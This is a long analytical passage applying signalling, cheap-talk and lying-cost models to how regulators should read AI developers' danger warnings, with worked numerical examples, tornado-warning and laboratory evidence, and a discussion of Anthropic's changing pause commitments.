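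Developers also make honest mistakes, so a false alarm does not prove bias. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to insiders whose private information is sometimes wrong. They found that dishonest insiders can manipulate share prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, and suggested that markets may need limits on insiders' trading. The equivalent for AI would be to bar executives from trading their company's shares around the time of a warning.

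### When nobody learns whether the warning was true

Reputation works only if listeners eventually compare what the sender said with what happened. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explicitly assumes that the sender's report changes neither the state of the world nor what the receiver can later observe about it. A warning that regulators heed breaks this assumption, because their precautions may prevent the accident that would have confirmed the warning.

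Suppose that, in the example, the truth comes out after only one warning in ten. The expected loss from lying falls to a tenth, and the biased developer will always tell the truth about the first system only if it cares at least 60 times as much about the second as about the first. If the truth never came out, the developer would sometimes lie however much it cared about the future.

Events test reassurances better than they test warnings. If a developer calls a dangerous system safe and regulators relax, the accident that follows shows that the claim was false. Concern for reputation should therefore discourage developers from understating danger more than from overstating it, as long as people can see the harm, trace it to the system and survive it.

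### Why an aligned adviser may deny a danger

Sobel, Bénabou and Laroque all assumed that a well-meaning sender tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether she would. In his model, applied here to AI regulation, an adviser tells a regulator whether a system is dangerous or safe. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and her evidence is usually but not always right. She is either aligned, wanting exactly what the regulator wants, or biased, always wanting the strictest response, and the regulator does not know which. The regulator responds with its estimate of the probability of danger and loses the squared difference between that estimate and the truth, counting danger as 1 and safety as 0. It then learns the truth, revises its opinion of the adviser, and receives her advice on a second, unrelated decision.

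The aligned adviser wants a good reputation only so that the regulator will listen to her next piece of advice.

In any equilibrium where messages carry information, the biased adviser warns more often than the aligned one. If she did not, she could warn without hurting her reputation, and would do so every time. A warning therefore always lowers the reputation of the adviser who gives it, even if it proves true.

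Suppose an adviser's evidence is right three times in four, and a regulator thinks she is equally likely to be aligned or biased. Suppose also that an aligned adviser reports truthfully and a biased one, who cares equally about the two decisions, always warns. The regulator's belief that the adviser is aligned drops from 50 percent to 43 percent after a warning that proves true, and to 20 percent after one that proves false. If she says the system is safe, that belief rises to 100 percent, even if the system turns out to be dangerous, because a biased adviser would have warned.

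Now suppose an aligned adviser finds evidence of danger, which makes danger 75 percent likely. She compares two amounts:

- If she warns, the regulator responds with 0.583, and its expected loss is 0.215. If she says "safe", it responds with 0.25, and its expected loss is 0.438. The truth saves 0.222 on this decision.
- On the next decision, the regulator's expected loss is 0.1875 if it is sure that she is aligned and 0.2061 on average if she has just warned. The truth costs 0.0186 there.

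Let x₁ be the weight of the present decision and x₂ the weight of the next one. She tells the truth if

0.222 × x₁ ≥ 0.0186 × x₂

The next decision can therefore weigh up to about 12 times as much as this one. If it weighs 20 times as much, she denies a danger that she believes in, so that the regulator will trust her when more is at stake. The limit depends on how suspicious the regulator is at the start:

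| Initial probability that the adviser is biased | Probability that she is aligned, after a true warning | After a false warning | Most that the next decision can weigh before she denies dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% (from 80%) | 50% | 34 times as much |
| 50% | 43% (from 50%) | 20% | 12 times as much |
| 80% | 16% (from 20%) | 6% | 7 times as much |

Suspicion of alarmists thus makes it more likely that an aligned adviser will keep quiet. The biased adviser in this example warns regardless.

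When aligned advisers start hiding dangers to protect their reputations, each warning becomes more likely to come from a biased adviser. Warnings then do more damage to an adviser's reputation and have less effect on the regulator, which gives aligned advisers more reason to hide dangers. Morris proves that if the next decision matters enough, warnings eventually have so little effect that even biased advisers gain nothing from giving them. Both types then say the same things, and the regulator learns nothing. In the example with an even chance of bias, this happens as soon as the next decision weighs more than about 12 times as much as the present one.

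Morris points out that advice is sure to carry no information only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones. In that case, concern for reputation restrains the biased adviser but may also silence the aligned one. When the present decision matters much more, the aligned adviser speaks frankly, but the biased one has no reason to hold back.

### Fear of looking like a promoter, and fear of looking reckless

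A developer that sincerely wants good rules and has heard Sacks call warnings fear-mongering is in the position of Morris's adviser. If it finds that a model can break into computer networks, it can expect headlines calling its warning marketing, even if outsiders later confirm the finding. If it also expects its next models to be far more dangerous, it may play down this finding to save its credibility for later warnings. Critics who accuse every warner of hype would then hear fewer warnings from sincere developers, and a larger share of the remaining warnings would be hype.

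Mowshowitz and others suspect developers of playing danger down. For a developer under that suspicion, the argument reverses, because calling a system safe damages the developer's reputation even if the system is safe. An aligned developer whose tests found nothing may therefore say it is worried, so that it won't seem reckless when it reports on a more important system. With the same numbers, it does this if the later decision matters more than 12 times as much as the current one. A regulator who looks only for sales tricks and bids for regulation that would hurt rivals will miss this kind of false warning.

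Doubt about the direction of the bias can also help. Morris notes that if regulators think upward and downward bias equally likely, an aligned adviser with two possible messages can always tell the truth, because neither message makes the adviser look more biased than the other. With a finer scale of messages, however, advisers would avoid both extremes and choose messages near the middle. A developer worried about being accused of bias in either direction would then call most of its systems moderately concerning.

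The silencing effect also disappears if the adviser's evidence is never wrong and she cares enough about the future, or if she can prove afterwards what evidence she had. A developer that deposits its test results with an outside body before issuing a warning could later show that a false alarm was honest.

A record of who gave which warning restrains biased advisers and helps regulators identify them, but it also gives aligned advisers a reason to lie. Morris finds that regulators can end up better or worse off with a record, depending on how much the later decisions matter.

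*Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) shows that even an expert who says the suspect thing may not believe it. The paper adds a third period to Morris's model and a third kind of expert, who always tells the truth. Biased experts then have a reason to pass for truth-tellers early on by admitting that safe systems are safe. If they do this often enough, an aligned expert can set herself apart by warning about a system she knows to be safe, which never happens with only two periods.

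### Experts who want to look competent

The adviser in Morris's model worries about seeming biased. Many people who speak about AI, including scientists inside the companies, may worry more about seeming incompetent. One might expect this to make them accurate, since it will later be clear who was right.

Suppose everyone puts the probability of danger at 10 percent, and an expert whose evidence is right three times in four finds a sign of danger. By Bayes' rule the probability rises to 25 percent, so "safe" is still more likely to prove right than "dangerous". An expert who cares only about her record therefore says "safe" whatever she found, and listeners learn nothing. In this simple case, which Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse, she reports truthfully only if the prior probability of danger is between 25 and 75 percent. To report a danger that others put at 10 percent, she would need evidence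 that is right at least nine times in ten.

In *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 2006), the expert's evidence also varies in strength, and she would like to report how strong it is. The paper proves that she can send at most two distinguishable messages, one for each direction of the evidence. If listeners took her exact reports at face value and the prior were balanced, she would tone down a strong finding, because an extreme claim that turned out wrong would make her look poorly informed. Listeners would allow for this and she would adjust again, until her reports conveyed only the direction. In this model, listeners learn no more from a scientist who calls a danger "severe" than from one who calls it "real".

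Often listeners can't even learn which way the expert's evidence points. In the paper's example with two states and an expert of middling ability, the strongest possible evidence is only as good as the simple signal above, and most evidence is weaker. Messages then carry information only if the prior is between about 49.3 and 50.7 percent. Listeners learn nothing if the prior is below one third or above two thirds, however good the expert's reputation.

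The limit of two messages depends on the form Ottaviani and Sørensen assume for the evidence, and they construct another form that allows three. The finding that experts report less detail than they know holds more widely than the two-message limit. An expert who knows exactly how good she is can always convey some information.

They also let experts speak one after another about the same question. Each expert hears those before her, so the shared opinion grows more lopsided until the next expert finds it safest to agree regardless of her own evidence. From then on nobody adds information, although the question is still open. The tenth scientist to endorse or dismiss a warning may therefore add much less information than the second.

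### Evidence on false alarms

All these models assume that listeners keep track of who was wrong. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because the outcome is clear within hours and forecasters have no obvious stake in causing alarm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different shares of false alarms, using casualty data from 1986 onwards. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that a tornado is more likely to kill people where false alarms are more common than average. He also said that forecasters had set a higher threshold for warning. This reduced false alarms, but they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

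Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 responses from the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents' guesses about that share were unrelated to the actual figure, and they thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice false alarms and also act on warnings.

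The two findings are hard to reconcile. People who do not know how often warnings fail are unlikely to be reacting to the exact rate, though they may still react to a recent false alarm on their own street. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that lead to more deaths, and the surveys rely on what people say they do. Ordinary listeners may remember past warnings much less accurately than the models assume, which would give a developer less reason to fear being caught out by the public, although a regulator's staff could keep better records.

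*Cry Wolf Effect?* reports that on average 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false. A warning therefore still means a one in four chance of a tornado, which is far above the usual risk. Regulators who punish a developer for every alarm that proves false would discourage it from warning about unlikely disasters, which are the ones they most need to hear about early.

### An experiment on leaders who mislead

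The tornado studies involve no conflict of interest. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, created one in the laboratory with 690 people at Florida State University. Each of the five investors in a group could keep 7 points or invest them. Investing paid each investor the number of people who invested plus a hidden quality between 0 and 5, so nobody could gain unless the quality was at least 3. An adviser, whose information about the quality was usually 80 percent accurate, told the group whether to invest. The adviser earned 10 points if everybody invested and 2 otherwise, except at quality 0, when the adviser earned 10 only if nobody invested. At qualities 1 and 2, the adviser therefore gained if everybody invested, even though investing could not benefit the investors.

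Each group played 20 rounds with its adviser and learned the true quality after each one. In the four main versions, 14 percent of advisers consistently told investors to invest whenever that suited the adviser, while 52 percent consistently followed a more cautious rule. If an adviser called for investment and the quality turned out to be 0 or 1, about 0.7 fewer investors followed each of the next two calls. On the third call, the estimated drop was 0.4 investors, which could be due to chance.

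Advisers then moved to a new group, which saw their record. When they recommended investing, those who had never given bad advice persuaded an average of 4.08 of the five investors. Those who had given bad advice once persuaded 3.83, and those who had done so at least twice persuaded 2.92. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at bad advice caused by faulty information, which was a matter of luck, though some of the overall gap could have come from careless advisers being careless again.

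Caution also seems to have raised advisers' earnings. In groups with a history of low investment, advisers who called for investment only at a reported quality of 2 or more earned more than bolder or more timid ones. The advisers chose their own rules, so the successful ones may have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore ran a version in which a computer always followed the self-serving rule. Investors took the computer's advice 67 percent of the time, against 80 percent for human advisers, and the rule earned the adviser no more.

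These results support the idea that concern for future credibility restrains biased senders, in a setting where the truth came out every time and everyone knew that another round would follow. In theory, this restraint must end before the final rounds, and it would be weaker if a warning prevented anyone from learning the truth.

In one version, investors saw the same information about quality as the adviser before deciding. They followed calls to invest about as often, with an average of 4.00 of the five investing, compared with 4.01 in the basic version. Part of the adviser's influence therefore came from helping people act together, since nobody gains by investing alone. A developer's call for an industry-wide slowdown is similar if each company will slow down only when it expects the others to. A developer with a poor record could then fail to bring about a slowdown even if all its rivals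 had seen the same evidence of danger.

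## Costly signals and what makes a sacrifice informative

Reputation restrains a developer only if it expects to speak again and people eventually learn whether it was right. Most job applicants deal with an employer once, so they have no reputation for honesty to protect. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) found that a costly action can take the place of a reputation in informing employers, but only if it costs more for applicants whose claims are false.

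### Spence's condition

In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and an abler one is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Education makes nobody more productive. It costs less able workers 1 a unit and abler workers half as much, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each worker then buys either y units or none, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage. Only the abler workers buy education if

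2 − y < 1 < 2 − y/2

which holds when y is between 1 and 2. With y = 1.5, an abler worker is left with 1.25 after paying for her education, and a less able worker who copied her would be left with 0.5. The employer's belief that educated workers are abler then proves correct.

If education cost both kinds of worker the same, either both would get it or neither would, whatever the cost, and the employer would learn nothing. A bigger sacrifice is also not always more informative. An education requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, because both deter imitators.

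Signalling can leave everybody worse off. If half the workers are less able, half are more able, and nobody buys education, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less able get 1 and the more able get less than 1.5 after the cost of their education. Honest people may therefore prefer not to prove their honesty with a costly signal, so the lack of one doesn't prove bad faith.

### Withholding a model

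Suppose a developer gains 60 if others believe that its new model is dangerous, perhaps because they would then pass a law the developer wants. Withholding the model from the public means losing sales worth 100. If the model is dangerous, releasing it would also bring lawsuits costing 60, so withholding it costs only 40. A developer with a dangerous model therefore gains 60 − 40 = 20 by withholding it, while one with a safe model loses 100 − 60 = 40. Only the developer with the dangerous model withholds it, so anyone who sees a model withheld can be sure that it is dangerous.

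Restricted access can also create demand, for instance when a company keeps a model from the public but gives it to selected partners. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Spence notes that any other returns to a signal belong in the calculation. If the demand is worth 50, the net cost of withholding is minus 10 when the model is dangerous and 50 when it is safe. As long as withholding brings the full 60, developers with either kind of model withhold, and observers learn nothing from it.

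This lasts only if the audience is credulous, like the small investors who took every "buy" rating literally. Suppose instead that the reward is 60 times the audience's probability of danger, which starts at 10 percent. If every developer withheld, the reward would be only 6, and safe developers would go back to releasing their models. The adjustment stops when about one safe developer in 45 withholds. The audience then puts the probability of danger at 83 percent, and the reward of 50 just covers a safe developer's cost. The table shows what happens at other levels of demand:

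| Demand from restricted access | Cost of withholding a safe model | Share of safe developers who withhold | Probability of danger after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 2% | 83% |
| 70 | 30 | 11% | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 56% | 17% |
| 94 or more | 6 or less | 100% | 10% |

A sceptic who dismisses withholding a model as a marketing trick therefore has to assume either that the audience is gullible or that scarcity is worth almost as much to the developer as the lost sales.

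### Burned money

A signal that costs everyone the same can still be informative if senders gain different amounts from being believed. Suppose withholding a model costs every developer 50. Being believed is worth 60 to a developer with a dangerous model, because the government then helps to contain it, but only 20 to one with a safe model. Only the developer with the dangerous model withholds. If being believed were worth 60 to both, both would withhold, and if withholding cost 70, neither would. In general, an act separates the two types if the gain from being believed is more than the cost for a developer whose claim is true and less than the cost for one whose claim is false.

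In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) added this kind of cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. The sender can publicly destroy money as well as talk. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a pause in all its training, if the pause costs the same however dangerous its systems are.

Take the standard example again, with a true level of danger t and a developer that wants the response to be higher by b. Suppose regulators expect a developer at t to burn 2bt, and infer the level of danger from the amount burned. If a developer at t burns the amount meant for some other level s, its total loss is

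(s − t − b)² + 2bs = (s − t)² + b² + 2bt

This is smallest when s = t, so the developer burns the honest amount. With b = 0.05, a developer at 0.40 burns 0.040 and gets a response of 0.40, which is 0.05 below what it wants. Burning 0.045 would get it exactly the response it wants and remove a loss of 0.0025, but it would burn an extra 0.005.

Burning money works here because a developer with a more dangerous system wants stricter rules. A developer that wanted as much alarm as possible regardless of the truth would gain the same from a given response at every level of danger, so it would have no particular reason to burn the honest amount. The developer also needs enough money to burn. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) proved the original paper's conjecture that as the sender's budget shrinks, the possible outcomes approach those of ordinary cheap talk. Regulators must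 also know how to interpret the burning, since every equilibrium of the model without burning, including babbling, remains an equilibrium when burning is possible.

Kartik found an error in the paper's main theorem and proved a weaker version, in which senders use words for the lower categories and burn money only at the top of the scale. With a bias of 0.05, developers could say "mild" and "moderate" as before. Above 0.467, where words alone convey only "grave", each developer would reveal its exact level by burning between 0.044 and 0.098. Burning money helps most in that range, which is the widest of the three. Kartik also showed that, except in borderline cases, burning money cannot make words informative if they would be uninformative without it. At a bias of 0.3, a developer could reveal its exact level by burning money, but its words would add no information.

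Full revelation through burning costs the developer an average of 0.0525 at b = 0.05, compared with 0.0184 for three vague categories, so even a sincere developer would choose to be vague if it could.

### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The brief is about intentions, such as whether a government will keep a promise, and not about hidden facts, such as how dangerous a model is. It distinguishes four kinds:

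| Kind | When the sender pays | Examples in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration requirements, testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
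| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later | More interpretable models, work on investment standards |

In their brief, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner considered it a costly signal of restraint that Anthropic held back an early version of Claude until competitors had released similar products. They thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and testing, was a less successful signal because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among its rivals. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was criticising her own organisation.

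Anthropic's delay was largely a sunk cost, since it could not recover the months in which ChatGPT was winning users. Preparing a system card takes staff time, a trivial expense for a large company whether or not its model is dangerous.

### What became of the commitments

System cards became common, but OpenAI and Google had delayed some of theirs by May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a "frontier" model. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for, and how the signal's meaning shifts in response to perverse incentives. Both questions apply here, because a company that decides for itself which models need a card can leave out those whose cards would be awkward to publish.

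Anthropic did not stay behind its competitors for long. A critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models, which it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

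The pause pledge lasted longer. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. They also describe an escape clause that at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version extended the clause to cases where a competitor was about to reach a danger level without equivalent safeguards.

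In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

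The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promises to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic risks much less by making these promises than it did with the old one, because it decides whether the conditions hold.

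Even the old pledge was weak evidence that Anthropic thought danger was near. Suppose a developer would lose 200 by keeping a promise to pause. A developer who sees a 90 percent chance of reaching the danger level expects to lose 180 by promising, and one who sees a 10 percent chance expects to lose 20. If looking responsible is worth 60 to both, only the second makes the promise. A developer who would pause anyway loses little by promising, so a pledge is better evidence that a company is willing to pause than that it expects to have to.

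The pledge also affected Anthropic's incentives in describing its models. Declaring that a model had reached a new level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, and Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that this gave it an incentive not to declare. In the first examples of Bayes' rule, a warning from a reluctant developer raised a 10 percent estimate much further than a warning from one that spoke up freely. Silence from the reluctant developer lowered the estimate only to 5.5 percent, while silence from the freer one lowered it to 1.6 percent. Dropping the pledge may therefore have made Anthropic's alarms less informative and its reassurances more so. Williams and Freund similarly argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying release will not get the same reaction.

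They still came to support the change, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred that it be open about this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought that breaking the commitment openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher and said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

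A commitment ties a company's hands only if breaking it would seriously hurt the company. Anthropic lost some people's trust when it broke its pledge, but it later sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows what the valuation would have been had it kept the pledge, but the company could clearly bear the consequences of breaking it. Other developers can see this, so their promises to pause now deserve less weight unless a regulator or a contract enforces them.

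### Safety spending and delays as proof of sincerity

Defenders of AI companies often argue that the companies would not spend money on safety research or delay products if they did not believe their own warnings. That argument is incomplete without an estimate of what a company gains by looking sincere. If a reputation for caution accounts for 1 percent of Anthropic's valuation, it is worth $15 billion, nearly as much as the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. Even a company unworried about danger would pay up to that amount for that reputation.

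It also matters who pays. A chief executive who approves a safety budget is spending mostly shareholders' money, and Amodei says responsible practices also attract recruits. Kokotajlo risked $2 million of his own when he refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI. The sum was the same whether or not he was right about the danger, so it worked like burned money. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere if he cared mainly about being free to warn people, and weaker evidence if he expected his new career to make up the loss.

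Some safety spending is a reducible cost because it pays for itself. Research that makes a model easier to control, for example, also makes it easier to sell. Revenue lost to a delay is harder to recover if customers move to a rival in the meantime than if they wait. Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, and any revenue lost to that delay could turn out to be hard or easy to recover.

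An unrecoverable cost may still be evidence of something other than danger. Spence remarks that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability and not another, because its cost may vary with the first and not the second. A company loses little by delaying a new model that it lacks the computing capacity to serve, whether or not the model is dangerous. It also loses little if its customers, such as banks, pay extra for caution. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. A company that delays a model because it is short of chips may signal restraint without meaning to.

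Suppose that a model's danger leads its developer to delay it half the time, and that other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a wish for good publicity, independently lead to a delay 10 percent of the time. A delay then has a probability of 55 percent if the model is dangerous and 10 percent if it is safe, so seeing one raises an observer's estimate of danger from 10 percent to 38 percent. If the other reasons lead to a delay 30 percent of the time, the probabilities are 65 and 30 percent, and the estimate rises only to 19 percent. An observer can look for signs of a chip shortage by checking whether the company also rationed its older products, as it probably would if it were short of chips.

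If a company delays one model but releases its others on schedule, the delay is better evidence about that model than a steady safety budget is. The budget, like a warning repeated for thirteen years, may come from a sincere fear of AI in general, but it does not distinguish the company's dangerous models from its harmless ones.

A developer's failure to make a sacrifice does not prove that its warnings are insincere, though some critics treat it as proof. Karpf observed that Amodei's concern had not been strong enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. But a developer that thinks slowing down alone would hand the lead to more reckless rivals has a reason to keep going however worried it is, and a developer with no worries will also keep going. If both keep going, outsiders cannot tell them apart by that choice.

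## Exaggeration when lying has a cost

A delay costs a developer money whatever it says about the reasons. A false statement can also hurt the developer if it leads to fines, lawsuits or a bad conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models senders who can lie but lose more the further they stray from the truth. The model falls between cheap talk, where senders lose nothing by lying, and evidence that nobody can fake. Kartik names several sources of the loss. An audit may expose a lie and bring a penalty, doctoring records takes time and money, and experiments suggest that many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it.

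### The reporting rule

As in Crawford and Sobel's model, a developer whose system has danger level t wants a response of t + b. Here the developer must also claim a danger level, m, and loses an extra k(m − t)², where k is the intensity of the lying cost. With k = 0.5, the developer loses half as much from a claim 0.1 away from the truth as from a response 0.1 away from the one it wants. Doubling the size of a lie quadruples the loss from lying.

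Let r(t) be the claim that a developer at t makes, and suppose for now that each level of danger has its own claim, so that regulators can work back from the claim to the truth. A developer at t could also send the claim that belongs to another level s. Its loss would then be

(s − t − b)² + k(r(s) − t)²

In equilibrium it must do best by choosing s = t. If it moves s slightly above t, the first term falls at the rate 2b, because the response gets closer to what it wants. The second term rises at the rate 2k(r(t) − t) × r′(t), where r′(t) is the slope of the report. The two rates must be equal, which gives

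r′(t) = b / [k(r(t) − t)]

The slope of the claim is therefore b divided by the product of k and the current exaggeration. When the exaggeration is below b/k, the slope is above 1, so the claim rises faster than the true danger and the exaggeration grows. At b/k it would stop growing. A developer with a harmless system has no reason to exaggerate, because nobody can mistake its system for a safer one. The exaggeration thus starts at zero and rises towards b/k without reaching it.

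Kartik's exact solution confirms this. Rearranged, it says that the exaggeration is

(b/k) × (1 − e^(−kr/b))

where the bracket starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the claim r grows. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, found the same limit of b/k on a scale with no top.

With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, the limit on exaggeration is 0.10. A developer at 0.40 claims 0.499, and regulators correctly respond with 0.40. Its loss is 0.0074. If it claimed 0.40, regulators would treat it as a developer at 0.302 that had exaggerated, and its loss would be 0.022. If it claimed 0.55, it would get the response it wants, 0.45, but its loss from lying would be 0.011.

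### Why the strongest claims bunch together

Almost every developer in this model overstates the danger, and regulators are not deceived on average because they deduct the right amount. The developer bears the cost of exaggerating and gains nothing from it. Kartik compares this with the education that workers acquire in Spence's model. One developer cannot stop exaggerating by itself, because regulators would still deduct the usual amount from its honest figure.

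The deduction fails near the top of the scale. A developer at 0.90 would have to claim 1, and developers with more dangerous systems have no higher claim left. Kartik proves that no lying cost, however high, lets every developer reveal its exact level on a scale like this. Developers with the most dangerous systems all make the strongest claim instead. In the example, this group starts at 0.878 rather than 0.90, because developers just below 0.90 would rather join it and get a response of 0.939, the group's average, than reveal their own level.

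In the table, b stays at 0.05 and k varies. As before, a catastrophic system is one above 0.9, so the prior probability of catastrophe is 10 percent.

| Lying cost k | Limit of exaggeration (b/k) | Levels revealed exactly | Response to the strongest claim | Probability of catastrophe after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Everyone claims 1 | None | 0.733 for the gravest wording | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Up to 0.80 | 0.90 | 50% |
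| 0.5 | 0.10 | Up to 0.88 | 0.94 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.05 | Up to 0.93 | 0.97 | 100% |

In the first row, where k is below about 0.002, the cost of lying is so low that every developer claims the maximum. Regulators can then learn only from the free comments that come with the claim, and these convey the same three categories as cheap talk.

Kartik and colleagues show that when the scale has no top, a developer can reveal every level of danger exactly, however small the cost of lying. A probability stops at 100 percent, and the vocabulary of danger stops at "extinction". A count of the networks that a model broke into has no such limit, so it leaves more room to distinguish a very bad result from a worse one.

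### Reading inflated warnings

Regulators should read a plain statement as an exaggeration. When k is 0.25, a claim of 0.90 means 0.70 and a claim of 0.95 means 0.75. Both claims are inflated, but regulators can still tell the two systems apart. A claim of 1 could come from a system at 0.81 or at 0.99, so the most extreme claims are the least useful for distinguishing between systems.

A sincere developer also has to exaggerate. Suppose a developer has no bias, but regulators expect every developer to have a bias of 0.05 and a k of 0.5. If its system is at 0.40, its best claim is about 0.47, which regulators read as 0.37, so their response is milder than the developer thinks right. A critic who later compares the 0.47 with the test results will find a real exaggeration, but not evidence that the developer wanted to mislead.

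Developers can avoid the cost of lying by being vague. Kartik extends the model to statements such as "the danger is somewhere between 0.4 and 1", and assumes that a vague statement has no lying cost if the truth lies within its range. "Our model could cause a catastrophe" is a vague statement of this kind, because it is true even if the chance is tiny. Kartik's equilibrium still holds if regulators treat a vague claim as they would the mildest claim it includes, because a developer that wants alarm then gains nothing by being vague. If regulators responded to the worst case instead, every developer would have an incentive to say "could".

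Lying costs also weaken the case for letting developers regulate themselves. Dessein (2002) showed that when talk is free, a decision maker facing a small bias does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice. At b = 0.05, a developer choosing the rules would set them 0.05 too high, an average squared error of 0.0025, while regulators relying on cheap talk would have an error of 0.0159. Kartik finds that this reverses once k is at least 0.25 and the bias is below 3/16. At k = 0.25, regulators who keep the decision have an error of only about 0.0007. The developer also does better when lying is costly. At k = 0.5 its average loss, including lying costs, is 0.0069, against 0.0184 under cheap talk.

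### Listeners who take claims literally

Some listeners don't correct for exaggeration. Small investors took analysts' ratings at face value, and many people who hear an executive on television probably do the same. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) adds such listeners to the model and removes the lying cost. Naive listeners still give the developer a reason to limit its exaggeration, because if it exaggerates too much, they react more strongly than it wants.

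When a share α of listeners is naive, the developer overstates the danger by b/α as long as the scale has room. If half the audience is naive and b is 0.05, it adds 0.10 to the true level up to 0.88, and claims the maximum of 1 for any higher level. Up to 0.88, sophisticated listeners subtract 0.10 and learn the exact level. Naive listeners respond 0.10 too strongly, twice the excess the developer wants. The developer accepts this because a lower claim would make sophisticated listeners think the system is safer than it is.

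A campaign teaching people to distrust AI companies could make the exaggeration worse. If it reduced the naive share from half to a quarter, the exaggeration would double to 0.20, and so would the errors of the remaining naive listeners. Sophisticated listeners would also learn less, since developers would reveal exact levels only up to 0.80. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the speaker's bias is safer than educating the audience. They also show that an entirely naive audience does better than an entirely sophisticated one facing cheap talk. In the example, the naive audience's average squared error is 0.0024, compared with 0.0159 for the sophisticated audience, because naive listeners are wrong by only 0.05 while sophisticated ones learn only which category the level falls in.

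In any mixed audience, an individual is still better off being sophisticated than naive, and the smaller the naive minority, the more it is deceived.

The result also depends on what the developer wants. If it wants only a certain average response, for example because legislators follow the average voter, Kartik and colleagues find that it gets exactly that average when the scale has no upper limit. Sophisticated listeners respond correctly, and naive ones overreact by just enough to bring the average to the developer's target.

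Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, added senders who always tell the truth. She found that a sophisticated receiver may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. That makes sense if exaggerators mostly make the strongest claims, so that a slightly weaker claim is more likely to come from someone honest.

These models assume that exaggeration settles at a level listeners can learn, but it may not when speakers compete. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders, whose preferences the receiver did not know, sent messages at the same time. Both exaggerated, the exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down. Reasoning a few steps ahead and learning from experience could explain only part of this. Rival AI developers competing for attention are more like these senders than like Kartik's single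 sender.

### What a false warning can cost a developer

The size of k depends on the kind of statement, and is probably highest for claims about what a model did in a test, because an outside auditor can read the logs. If auditors caught five false reports in ten instead of one, the expected penalty and k would rise fivefold, and the limit of exaggeration would fall to a fifth of its previous level.

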